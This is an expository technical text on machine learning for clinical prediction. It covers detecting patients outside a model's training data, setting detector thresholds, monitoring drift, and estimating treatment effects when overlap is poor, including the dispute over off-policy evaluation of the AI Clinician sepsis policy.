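Another approach is to use calibration errors from similar patients until the new patient's own outcomes are available. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, developed such a method and tested it on data from finance, retail and electricity. They also proved a limit that applies to patients. Even if all of the new case's earlier outcomes are known, without an assumption that links the new case to earlier ones, two situations can produce identical data up to the moment of the forecast, although the interval is certain to contain the outcome in one and misses it half the time in the other.

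## Detecting patients outside the training data

Measuring coverage for unfamiliar patients, or calibrating separately for them, requires knowing who they are. A novelty score is a number f(x) that measures how unlike the training patients a record x is, and a detector flags the patient when f(x) reaches a threshold λ. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose a novelty score and fit it to the training patients.
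2. Choose groups of patients who could realistically be unfamiliar, keep them out of the training data, and check whether they score higher than ordinary patients.
3. Set λ, which determines how many ordinary patients the detector flags by mistake.
4. Check that forecasts for flagged patients are in fact worse.

The main comparisons on hospital records focus on the second step. The fourth step matters more to a hospital, because flagging a patient whose forecast is fine wastes a doctor's attention.

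### Distances, reconstructions and densities

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the training average, allowing for the way measurements vary together:

d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here μ lists the training averages, and the matrix Σ contains each measurement's variance and each pair's covariance. Suppose creatinine and urea, which both rise when the kidneys fail, have a correlation of 0.9 among the training patients. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient whose creatinine is two standard deviations above average and whose urea is two below has a distance of 8.9. Checking each measurement separately would treat these two patients alike.

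The distance assumes that the training patients form a single cloud around their average. If half of them are newborns and half are 80 years old, the average age is 40, and a 40-year-old gets an age distance of zero despite resembling nobody in the data. The distance to the k-th nearest training patient avoids this:

f(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training record. For the 40-year-old, it is about 40 years. The choice of k determines how many similar cases count as enough. With k = 1, a single odd patient in the training data makes the next one like it look familiar, while with k = 50 it takes fifty.

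An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. Its novelty score is the reconstruction error,

f(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

where E compresses and D rebuilds. Because the few numbers cannot hold everything, the network keeps the patterns that are common in the training data, and it rebuilds records that break those patterns badly. In the kidney example, a linear autoencoder with one number could learn that creatinine and urea rise together. It would rebuild a patient at (2, 2) perfectly and turn a patient at (2, −2) into (0, 0), an error of 8. It would also rebuild a patient at (10, 10) perfectly, because that patient follows the usual pattern to an unusual extreme. Real autoencoders are not linear, but nothing guarantees a large error in such cases.

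Density models estimate how probable each kind of record is and use f(x) = −log p(x) as the score. A normalising flow, for instance, learns a reversible function T that turns the training records into a standard normal distribution, and computes

log p(x) = log p_normal(T(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of T, which corrects for the stretching and squeezing. Researchers usually group autoencoders and nearest-neighbour methods with density models, although those do not compute a probability.

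Add-on detectors, which the literature calls "post-hoc", work on a classifier that already exists. Some of them measure distances inside the network, for example the Mahalanobis distance between a patient's internal representation and the training patients with each outcome. Others use only the classifier's confidence. If p is the predicted risk of death, the simplest such score is

f(x) = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

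Uncertainty calculated from the predicted risk is highest when that risk is 50% and falls towards zero as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble, or between repeated runs of one model with dropout, can also serve as a score of how unlike the training data a patient is.

### Groups of patients to test on

A detector's AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give familiar patients the higher scores.

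Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, ran one of the first broad tests on hospital records. They trained networks to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data covered 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many American hospitals. They withheld one group at a time to serve as the unfamiliar patients. These groups included women, men, Black patients, white patients, emergency admissions, planned admissions, and patients with kidney failure, epilepsy or thyroid disease.

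In the Boston data, nearly every uncertainty estimate failed to detect these groups, except for newborns, who differed from the training patients on more variables than any other group. An autoencoder and a simple density model also struggled, though less badly.

Many of the groups showed statistically significant differences from the remaining patients on a large share of variables, but such differences are weak evidence that an individual patient can be recognised as belonging to a group. With 2,000 patients in a group and 16,000 others, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation is highly significant, yet a random member of the group has a higher value than a random other patient only 53% of the time. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted the eICU records, they found the planned admissions scattered among the other patients.

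The group a developer chooses therefore largely determines the result. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, recommend three kinds, each with a clinical reason to expect trouble:

- patients whom the study's fixed criteria exclude, such as those outside its age range
- patients whom it excludes for now, because of a treatment or stage of illness that will change
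- patients with a new disease, or one that is rare in the training data.

If the excluded patients are too few, the developer can withhold a group from the training data and refit the detector without it.

The team applied this to intensive care records from Amsterdam. The task was to forecast readmission or death within seven days of leaving intensive care, so patients on their last day there counted as familiar. Because a doctor might use such a tool too early, the team also tested patients who were still four to five days from discharge, and a normalising flow distinguished them from the familiar patients almost perfectly. The flow also scored patients on a ventilator as less familiar, although no variable recorded ventilation directly, and it detected patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

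For COVID-19, the flow scored above 0.90, while the autoencoder and two other models scored above 0.70. The flow scored above 0.90 for both 130 confirmed patients and 140 suspected ones, so it may have detected something the groups shared other than the infection. Several years of change in care and recording could have contributed, because the public version of the Amsterdam data ends in 2016.

Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn that the outcomes that matter most in medicine are often rare, so a detector may flag patients who will have them simply because the training data contain few such patients. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned to intensive care. If a hospital withholds forecasts for flagged patients, it then has no forecasts for the patients who most need attention. Developers should compare how often the detector flags patients who had the outcome with how often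 it flags those who did not.

Developers can also check why a detector flags particular patients. A method called SHAP divides a patient's novelty score among the variables that contributed to it. To test these explanations, the developer can split the data on one variable, such as heart rate, train the detector on patients from one side of the split, and see whether heart rate ranks high among the reasons for flagging patients from the other. Clinicians can also review the highest-scoring patients and judge whether the variables behind each flag make medical sense.

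### Twenty-four detectors on two databases

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared seven density models with 17 add-on detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. It applied each add-on detector to three networks that forecast death in hospital: a plain multilayer network, a transformer, and a ResNet, which adds shortcuts between layers.

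For far shift, they trained on one database and treated the other as unfamiliar. For near shift, they split a single database either by age, treating patients over 70 as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, or by the unit that first admitted the patient, treating the cardiac vascular unit as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for selected methods.

| Novelty score | Far shift, trained on eICU | Far shift, trained on MIMIC-IV | First care unit, MIMIC-IV | Age, eICU | Age, MIMIC-IV |
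|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.497 | 0.516 |
| Mahalanobis distance in ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.516 | 0.554 |
| k-th nearest neighbour in ResNet | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.543 |
| Confidence of plain network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.463 | 0.524 |
| Confidence of transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.481 | 0.534 |

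Several methods detected far shift almost perfectly, but their inputs included how many times staff had taken each measurement. A detector could use these counts to tell the databases apart without recognising anything unusual about a patient's illness.

Every method was close to chance at detecting patients by age, and the best AUROC for detecting them by first care unit was 0.80. The detectors may have missed real differences between age groups, or many patients under 70 may have records like those of older patients. If no method could distinguish 90% of the younger group from the training patients, a detector that ranked the other 10% perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Most of the younger group would then not be out of support, and their forecasts might be good.

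Artificial changes remove this ambiguity because the altered value is known to be wrong. The team multiplied one variable in each record by 10, 100 or 1,000. Similar errors occur in practice when, for example, a laboratory switches creatinine from mg/dL to µmol/L, which multiplies every result by 88. On eICU, the autoencoder's AUROC rose from 0.805 at a factor of 10 to 0.900 at 1,000. The best method at a factor of 10 was the local outlier factor, with an AUROC of 0.844. It compares how densely other records surround a given record with how densely they surround its neighbours. Some altered records may still have looked ordinary, because multiplying a value near zero by 10 leaves it near zero.

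The normalising flow's results show why developers have to test detectors on their own data rather than choose one by its reputation. It was among the best detectors in Amsterdam and perfect on one far-shift test, but its AUROC for first care unit was 0.318, which is worse than chance. One possible explanation is that a density score can fall below chance when unfamiliar patients vary less than the training patients and sit near the middle of their distribution, where the density is high. Researchers have found similar failures with images.

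Later work has not overturned the main result. Azizmalayeri's thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (July 2026), still concludes that current methods detect obvious cases but struggle with subtler shifts. The problem extends beyond hospital records to medical images. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020), Cao, Huang and colleagues found that detectors for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides missed images close to the training data.

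Near shift is not always hard to detect, however. In *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, methods with built-in autoencoders were trained on lymph node slides, some containing metastatic cancer, and identified lymphoma slides as outside the training data almost perfectly. Detection based on the uncertainty of other classifiers' predictions had an AUROC of about 0.6 in some cases. The difference between the diseases was visible in the tissue, and the two slide collections may also have differed in staining or scanning.

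Researchers are still developing new detection scores, mainly with images. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) score a new case by how much adding it would increase the diversity of the training set, and report the best results so far on several image benchmarks. The score would still need to be tested on hospital records.

### Why confidence can do worse than chance

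In the far-shift test with MIMIC-IV as training data, the plain network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.134 for detecting patients from the other database. In random pairs with one patient from each database, the network thus assigned higher confidence to the outside patient than to the Boston patient from MIMIC-IV 87% of the time.

Model A from the lactate example predicts a 50% risk at a lactate of 4, inside the training range, which gives the highest possible novelty score of 0.5. At a lactate of 10, it predicts 99.8%, so the score is 0.002. A detector using this score would flag patients with a lactate near 4 and pass one at 10. Detection gets worse further from the training data, as the theorem by Hein and colleagues predicts. When the benchmark team multiplied a variable in eICU by 10, 100 and 1,000, the AUROC of the plain network's confidence fell from 0.405 to 0.271 and then to 0.142.

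Temperature scaling does not help, because with two outcomes it does not change how patients rank by confidence. Its AUROC in the far-shift test was 0.133. Reversing the score would not help either. The same kind of network had an AUROC of 0.512 in the far-shift test on eICU and 0.660 for first care unit, so a reversed score would have performed worse than chance on both.

The transformer did better, with an AUROC above 0.6 in both far-shift tests. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained the three networks on artificial data with two variables. The transformer's confidence still increased in some directions away from that data, so its design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

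Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, propose a correction. The last layer of a classifier computes the score for each outcome as a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it. The weights are fixed, so when the gap between the scores grows without limit, at least one output of the earlier layer must do so too. The corrected novelty score adds a penalty for such outputs:

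f(x) + c · ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖

h(x) lists the outputs of the earlier layer, c sets the weight of the penalty, and τ is a limit slightly above almost all the outputs that familiar patients produce. For hospital records, τ was 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of those outputs.

The correction improved the AUROC of the simple confidence score by an average of 45.6% on artificially scaled records from five datasets, and by an average of 41.1% in the tests that swapped eICU and MIMIC-IV. But a patient with ordinary values in a new combination may not produce any extreme outputs, in which case the penalty is zero. The correction fixes a flaw in confidence scores under far shift but helps little with near shift.

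### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold λ at a percentile of the novelty scores of familiar patients whose data were not used to fit the detector. With λ at the 95th percentile, the detector flags 5% of familiar patients. How many unfamiliar patients it catches depends on which novelty score it uses.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of out-of-support patients and 5% of the rest, and 2% of patients are out of support. Among 10,000 patients, 200 are out of support and the detector flags 190 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. Of its 680 flags, 190 are right, or 28%. In general,

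share of flags that are right = sπ / [sπ + r(1 − π)]

where s is the share of out-of-support patients that the detector flags, r is the share of the others that it flags, and π is the share of patients who are out of support. At a new hospital where 20% of patients are out of support, the same detector would be right in 83% of its flags.

The detector in this example is excellent, with an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The next table uses the same assumption for other AUROC values, with 5% of familiar patients flagged and 2% of all patients unfamiliar.

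| AUROC | Out-of-support patients flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 8% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 12% |
| 0.965 | 82% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 28% |

In the benchmark, the best AUROC is about 0.57 for age and 0.80 for first care unit. Lowering λ catches more unfamiliar patients but also flags many more familiar ones. To catch 95% of unfamiliar patients, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would have to flag 68% of familiar ones. Raising λ reduces both percentages. If the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 flags only 1% of familiar patients, it still catches 83% of unfamiliar ones, and 63% of the patients it flags are unfamiliar.

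A trajectory model may score the same patient every hour, so false flags can accumulate over a stay. If each hourly score has a 5% chance of a false flag and the scores are independent, 71% of familiar patients will get at least one false flag within a day. The true figure is lower because successive scores for one patient are similar, but a developer should still set λ from whole stays rather than single hours.

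The right threshold also depends on what happens when a patient is flagged. More false flags are acceptable if the system shows the doctor a note suggesting a second look than if it withholds the forecast, as COMPOSER does.

### Whether flagged patients are predicted worse

Many tests of detectors measure only whether a group gets high scores, but some also check the forecasts. The detectors tested by Ulmer and colleagues recognised emergency admissions in MIMIC-III barely better than chance. The AUROC for predicting death in this group was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most of the networks on ordinary test patients. A hospital that had trained its model without such patients would have received worse forecasts with no reliable warning.

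The same study also showed that a model can predict well for patients unlike those in its training data. When the team plotted MIMIC-III and eICU together, the two databases hardly overlapped, yet networks trained on one predicted deaths well in the other. A perfect detector would have flagged almost every patient from the second database, and a hospital that withheld forecasts for flagged patients would have lost a useful model.

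A forecast can be accurate even when the patient is unlike the training data. A novelty score measures how rare a patient's record is, not how far the predicted risk is from the real one. A rare record may differ from the others only in ways that do not matter for the outcome. A model can also extrapolate correctly, either by luck or because the relation it learned still holds outside the training data.

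Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, make the connection between novelty and error a routine part of testing a model at another hospital. They used data on 10,693 patients in five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They held out each hospital in turn, trained a logistic regression on the other four to forecast death within 30 days, and trained an autoencoder to score how much each patient at the held-out hospital differed from patients at the other four. The autoencoder should be trained on patients who were not used to train the forecasting model, because otherwise the comparison is biased.

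They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Error increased with novelty at all five hospitals. At one, it rose gradually across the 90% of patients with the lowest novelty scores, then sharply across the remaining 10%. With a threshold at the 90th percentile of the novelty score, flagged patients had markedly higher errors at every hospital. At three hospitals they made up a substantial share of all patients, and the team advises adapting the model to them. At the other two, they were few enough that the hospital could flag them and use the model as it is.

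The Brier score probably exaggerates the contrast. Even a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where p is the patient's risk. That is 0.029 for a 3% risk and 0.09 for a 10% risk, so if flagged patients are sicker, their scores will be higher even when their predicted risks are exactly right. The comparison also relies on few deaths. At the hospital with the sharp rise, 3.9% of 2,005 patients died, so a tenth of them would include about eight deaths on average. A more direct check is to compare observed with predicted deaths among flagged patients and among unflagged patients with similar predicted risks.

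Azizmalayeri's thesis reports that predictions were also worse for out-of-support patients in two other uses, forecasting falls and comparing intensive care units. Unreliable forecasts of falls could affect who gets preventive care. Comparisons of intensive care units are used to judge whole hospitals. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* explains that these comparisons commonly use the standardised mortality ratio, the number of deaths in a unit divided by the number that a risk model predicts for its patients. A unit whose ratio falls outside set limits may face a detailed review.

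Suppose a unit treats 2,000 patients in a year and the model predicts that 10% of them, or 200, will die. But 200 of the patients are unlike those in the model's training data, and their real risk under average care is 30%. The unit then has 180 deaths among the familiar patients and 60 among the others, so its ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 240/200 = 1.20. Chance alone would keep the ratio between about 0.87 and 1.13 in 95% of years, so the unit looks like a poor performer although its care is average. Reporting the ratio with and without flagged patients would show where the excess deaths come from.

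### Familiar patients whose outcomes have changed

A novelty score depends only on the record, so it cannot register a change in what happens to patients with that record. In probability terms,

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where x is the record and y is the outcome. Detectors examine p(x), the mix of records. If a new treatment halves the mortality of a common kind of patient, p(y | x) changes. A model that learned from earlier patients may still forecast a 20% risk of death where the real risk is now 10%, and if the early records look the same as before, every novelty score will be low. No improvement in detectors can fix this, because the information is not in the record.

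In the study of Dutch heart-valve patients, the team reweighted the patients at each outside hospital to match the mix in the training data, then compared the model's error on them with its error on test patients from the training hospitals. At three hospitals, matching removed or reduced the excess error, so the different mix of patients explained much of it. At a fourth, most of the excess remained. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say such a result could come from overfitting or from a different relation between patients' records and their outcomes.

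Surgeons at that hospital also reached the heart through the leg artery less often, in 56% of patients compared with 80% to 95% at the others. The model included this variable, so the reweighting should have accounted for it, but unrecorded differences in care may have accompanied it.

A hospital can detect a change in how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes only by checking the outcomes. If a model predicts 20 deaths among 100 patients who resemble the training data and 10 occur, the difference is 2.5 standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance. The hospital therefore has to keep checking calibration among patients it does not flag as unlike the training data.

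### Support changes over time

A patient is unfamiliar relative to a particular set of training data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* trains a separate autoencoder on each hospital's data, so the same patient can get a low score at one hospital and a high one at another. Familiarity also changes over time. A patient with COVID-19 lay outside the support of every model trained before 2020, but would fall within the support of a model retrained on enough such patients. If a team drops older records when retraining to keep its data current, patients on a treatment that has become rare may become unfamiliar again.

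Zadorozhny and colleagues list changes in the patient population, treatment and data collection as common causes of such shifts, and note that a model's accuracy can drop sharply within a couple of years. A hospital can learn most of what it needs to know from three figures, which take different amounts of time to collect.

A hospital can track the share of flagged patients immediately. If it sees 1,000 patients a month and sets λ to flag 5% of familiar ones, it should expect about 50 flags a month, and between 36 and 64 in most months. If the count jumps to 150, the hospital should immediately check which variables are responsible, because a new unit of measurement and a new disease need different responses. A steady count is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If 2% of patients became unfamiliar and the detector caught only a third of them, the monthly count would rise by about six,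 which is well within the normal variation.

Errors in predicted mortality among unflagged patients take longer to detect, because the outcomes have to occur first. If the model predicts 10% mortality for 1,000 patients in a month and the real rate has fallen to 8%, that month's complete outcomes are barely enough to detect the difference. Errors among flagged patients take the longest to detect because there are so few of these patients. Distinguishing a real risk of 15% from a predicted 10% requires roughly 140 flagged patients, or nearly three months at 50 a month.

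A team that retrains the forecasting model also needs to build a new detector, set a new threshold and repeat the tests on withheld groups, because the detector must describe the data that the current model learned from. If the team updates only the detector with recent records, a new kind of patient will soon get low novelty scores even though the forecasting model has never learned from such patients. The detector will then stop flagging them just as they become common.

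## Forecasting the effect of treatments that similar patients rarely received

Even when a patient resembles thousands of training patients, there can be too little data to forecast the effect of a treatment that doctors almost never gave to such patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low despite fluids. All but three received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. A doctor then uses a trajectory model to forecast a new patient's risk of death with and without vasopressors, and this patient's record is very similar to the others.

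If 399 of the 997 treated patients died, the estimated risk with vasopressors is 40%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 43%. If one of the three untreated patients died, the estimated risk without them is 33%, with an interval from 1% to 91%. A doctor who sees only the two point predictions might conclude that the drugs do harm. A novelty score calculated from the patient's record would not flag the problem, because the record has 1,000 close matches, even though only three of those patients went without vasopressors.

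Overlap is the condition that rules this out. For every history h that occurs among the patients, and every treatment a under comparison, it requires

P(A_t = a | H_t = h) > 0

where H_t is the patient's record up to time t and A_t is the treatment given then. The example meets this definition, since the probability of no vasopressors is 0.3%, but three patients are too few to be useful. Researchers therefore usually require a probability above some cut-off ε, such as 10%.

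Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, show that poor overlap is a form of the out-of-support problem. By Bayes' rule,

p(h | a) = P(a | h) · p(h) / P(a)

Suppose the 1,000 patients in septic shock are among 20,000 in intensive care, and 10,000 of the 20,000 received no vasopressors. Septic shock then makes up 5% of all patients but only 0.03% of those who received no vasopressors. A model trained on that group to predict risk without vasopressors has almost no cases of septic shock to learn from, even though the full dataset has 1,000.

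An ordinary forecast avoids this difficulty because it describes what happens under usual care, which for this patient includes vasopressors.

### Ten decisions in a row

Doctors in intensive care adjust treatment every few hours, so a developer may want to evaluate a whole policy, a rule for choosing a treatment in each state a patient can be in. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under a new policy from records of care under the old one. It relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends.

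Few patients receive treatment that matches a given policy at every decision. If each of ten decisions matches the policy 70% of the time, independently of the others, about 28 in 1,000 patients (0.7¹⁰) will have followed it throughout. With 20 decisions, fewer than one in 1,000 will have.

Importance sampling makes the matching patients stand in for everyone else. Each patient gets a weight

w = product over all decisions of π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

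where s_t is the patient's state, b is the probability that doctors choose the treatment actually given, and π is the probability that the new policy chooses it. If the policy always recommends a single treatment, π is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch reduces the patient's weight to zero. The weighted version of the method estimates the policy's value as Σ wR / Σ w, where R is the patient's outcome.

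In the example, each of the 28 patients has a weight of 1/0.028, or about 35. Suppose one of them had one recommended treatment that doctors chose only 1% of the time. That patient's weight would rise to about 2,500, as much as 70 of the others combined, and the estimate may depend largely on whether that patient survived.

The matching patients are also unrepresentative. If each decision has a 70% chance of agreeing with the policy, a patient with four decisions has a 24% chance of matching it throughout, compared with 1% for a patient with 13. The evaluation therefore relies heavily on short stays.

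### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents the AI Clinician, a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors. Every four hours, it assigns a patient's condition to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations. The team developed it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital, with survival to 90 days as the goal, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units elsewhere. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to those recommended.

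Earlier that year, three of the same researchers had helped write a warning about this kind of evidence, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The team trained its own sepsis policy on the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment could be evaluated on only 167 patients. These counts do not apply directly to the published AI Clinician, which is a different policy.

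Gottesman and colleagues found that one of their estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The only patients who matched that policy were those who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. Learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which had almost no recorded outcomes in this group.

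Low mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is also weak evidence that a learned policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and got similar curves for their learned policy, random doses and no treatment. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, which is enough to produce the pattern. The learned policy was also unstable. The team used clustering to group patients into 100 states, and when they restarted it from different random points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

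Jeter, Josef and colleagues began the open dispute in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), where they pointed out that a zero-drug policy had outscored the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 test runs. They argued that patients who die despite good care lower the doctors' score, but get almost no weight in the score of an AI policy that would have treated them differently. The AI policy can therefore improve its score by departing from the doctors' decisions in hard cases.

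Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied to Jeter and colleagues that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy does not benefit in the same way, because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did. They had also restricted it to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. They acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and stressed that the system was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for clinical use.

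The restriction is a safeguard for single decisions. An average state contains roughly 260 four-hour records, so 5% is about 13 of them, which is little evidence but much better than none. The restriction protects whole sequences much less, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply, and in the other 237 states at most 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. The reply also reports that simulated patients under the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. This confirms that the model reproduces usual care, where data are plentiful, but it does not test the treatments that doctors rarely chose. Jeter and colleagues' reproduction is also weak evidence, since it used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs and fluids. The most useful figure for settling the argument would be the number of patients who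 account for most of the weight in the published policy's score.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (January 2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, advised readers to ask for this number in any such study. They expected learning from past records to be most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to what doctors already do has more matching patients.

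Researchers still use past records to estimate how well a treatment policy would perform. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) did this for an AI that advises on sepsis, but also used expert ratings of the possible treatments for each case. Experts can rate a treatment even if no similar patients received it, though their ratings measure opinion rather than survival.

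### Estimated treatment probabilities and readable rules

The standard remedy is to estimate each patient's probability of receiving each treatment, called the propensity score, and to make no comparison when that probability is below a cut-off. A developer trains a classifier to predict the treatment from the patient's record. In the septic shock example, the classifier should give about a 0.3% probability of receiving no vasopressors, which is below a cut-off of 10%.

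A patient's estimated probability of receiving a treatment, called the propensity, does not show how many similar patients received it. Suppose 2% of 50,000 patients of one kind received a drug, and 50% of 20 patients of another kind did. A 5% cut-off rejects the first group, which has 1,000 treated patients, and accepts the second, which has ten. Jesson and colleagues demonstrated this problem using images of handwritten digits, each with an artificial treatment and outcome. Half of the images were nines, and one in nine of those was treated. There were still twice as many treated nines as treated examples of most other digits, yet a cut-off that looked reasonable began to reject nines, the group with the best-determined effect. Rejecting images by propensity could then give worse results than rejecting them at random.

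The classifier also extrapolates. It may assign a 50% probability of treatment to a patient unlike anyone in the data, who then passes the cut-off. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, therefore require two conditions at once:

overlap region = S^α ∩ B^ε

B^ε contains the records for which every treatment has a probability above ε. S^α is the smallest region that contains at least a share α of patients, such as 98%, and excludes distant outliers. When B^ε is used to evaluate a policy, only the treatments that the policy might recommend need a probability above ε.

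Their algorithm, OverRule, describes this region in rules that a doctor can read. It first learns rules that separate real patients from records filled with random values, which gives S^α. It then estimates the treatment probabilities and learns a second set of rules for the patients who pass the cut-off. On data from a job-training trial mixed with people from outside it, where trial membership served as the correct answer, the rules reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88 (the average of the shares correctly classified inside and outside the region). The propensity model they summarised scored 0.96, so the readable rules lost some accuracy.

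Oberst and colleagues also applied OverRule to patients who had received opioids after surgery, comparing doses above and below 450 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent. The overlap region covered 27% of the patients. Without further assumptions, researchers could learn little from these data about the effect of a higher dose on the other 73%.

Two surgeons and a medical student reviewed the rules and found them mostly consistent with their expectations. One rule puzzled them because it divided heart patients by whether they had also had urinary surgery. Hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures, which partly explains the rule, and the student took a catheter as a sign of more serious heart surgery. The rules for S^α mainly excluded features that were rare on their own, and seldom identified common kinds of surgery that never occurred together. OverRule can therefore miss new combinations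 of ordinary values, as many novelty scores do.

In a second application, the team examined which of 65,000 patients with urinary infections could be used to evaluate an antibiotic guideline. An infectious disease specialist confirmed that the rules identified mainly outpatients and uncomplicated inpatients, the patients for whom doctors apply the guideline in practice.

### Withholding uncertain treatment effects

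Jesson and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the treatment effect itself. For a patient with record x, let μ₁(x) be the expected outcome with treatment and μ₀(x) the expected outcome without it. The effect is μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), and its epistemic uncertainty is

Var[ μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) ]

across many plausible versions of the fitted networks, which they obtain with Monte Carlo dropout. The system makes no recommendation when this variance exceeds a threshold. In the septic shock example, simple standard errors are 1.6 percentage points for the risk with vasopressors and 27 for the risk without. The difference has a standard error of 27 points, nearly all of it due to the three untreated patients. Unlike a propensity cut-off, the variance takes the number of patients into account, and it should also rise for a patient who is unfamiliar under both treatments.

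They compared ways of choosing which recommendations to withhold, using benchmarks with simulated outcomes, where the true effect is known. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effect among the remaining cases for a method that fits a separate network for each treatment.

| Benchmark | Share withheld | At random | By propensity | By uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant health programme | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
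| Same, with no unmarried mothers in training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2016 causal inference competition | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Propensity hardly beat chance, and uncertainty gave the lowest error for all six types of model tested. Uncertainty's advantage was largest when the training data lacked a whole group of families, a gap that propensity is not designed to find.

One of the models was also trained to be uncertain about treatments that a patient did not receive. Developers can create examples for this training simply by switching the treatment in a real patient's data, whereas examples of unfamiliar patients are hard to construct.

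Hess, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation*, extend the approach to sequences of treatments given at irregular times. One part of their model encodes the patient's history in a hidden state that changes continuously as measurements and treatments arrive. A second part carries this state forward under a planned series of treatments. The network's weights are random and vary over time, so each draw of the weights gives a forecast with a different mean and variance. The spread of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

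Hess and colleagues tested their model on simulated tumours treated with chemotherapy, radiotherapy or both. Its 95% to 99% intervals almost always contained at least the stated share of outcomes. An earlier model with Monte Carlo dropout had wider intervals, but they often contained less than the stated share. When the team withheld the most uncertain forecasts, the error in the estimated treatment effects fell for their own model. For the dropout model, the result was close to that of withholding forecasts at random.

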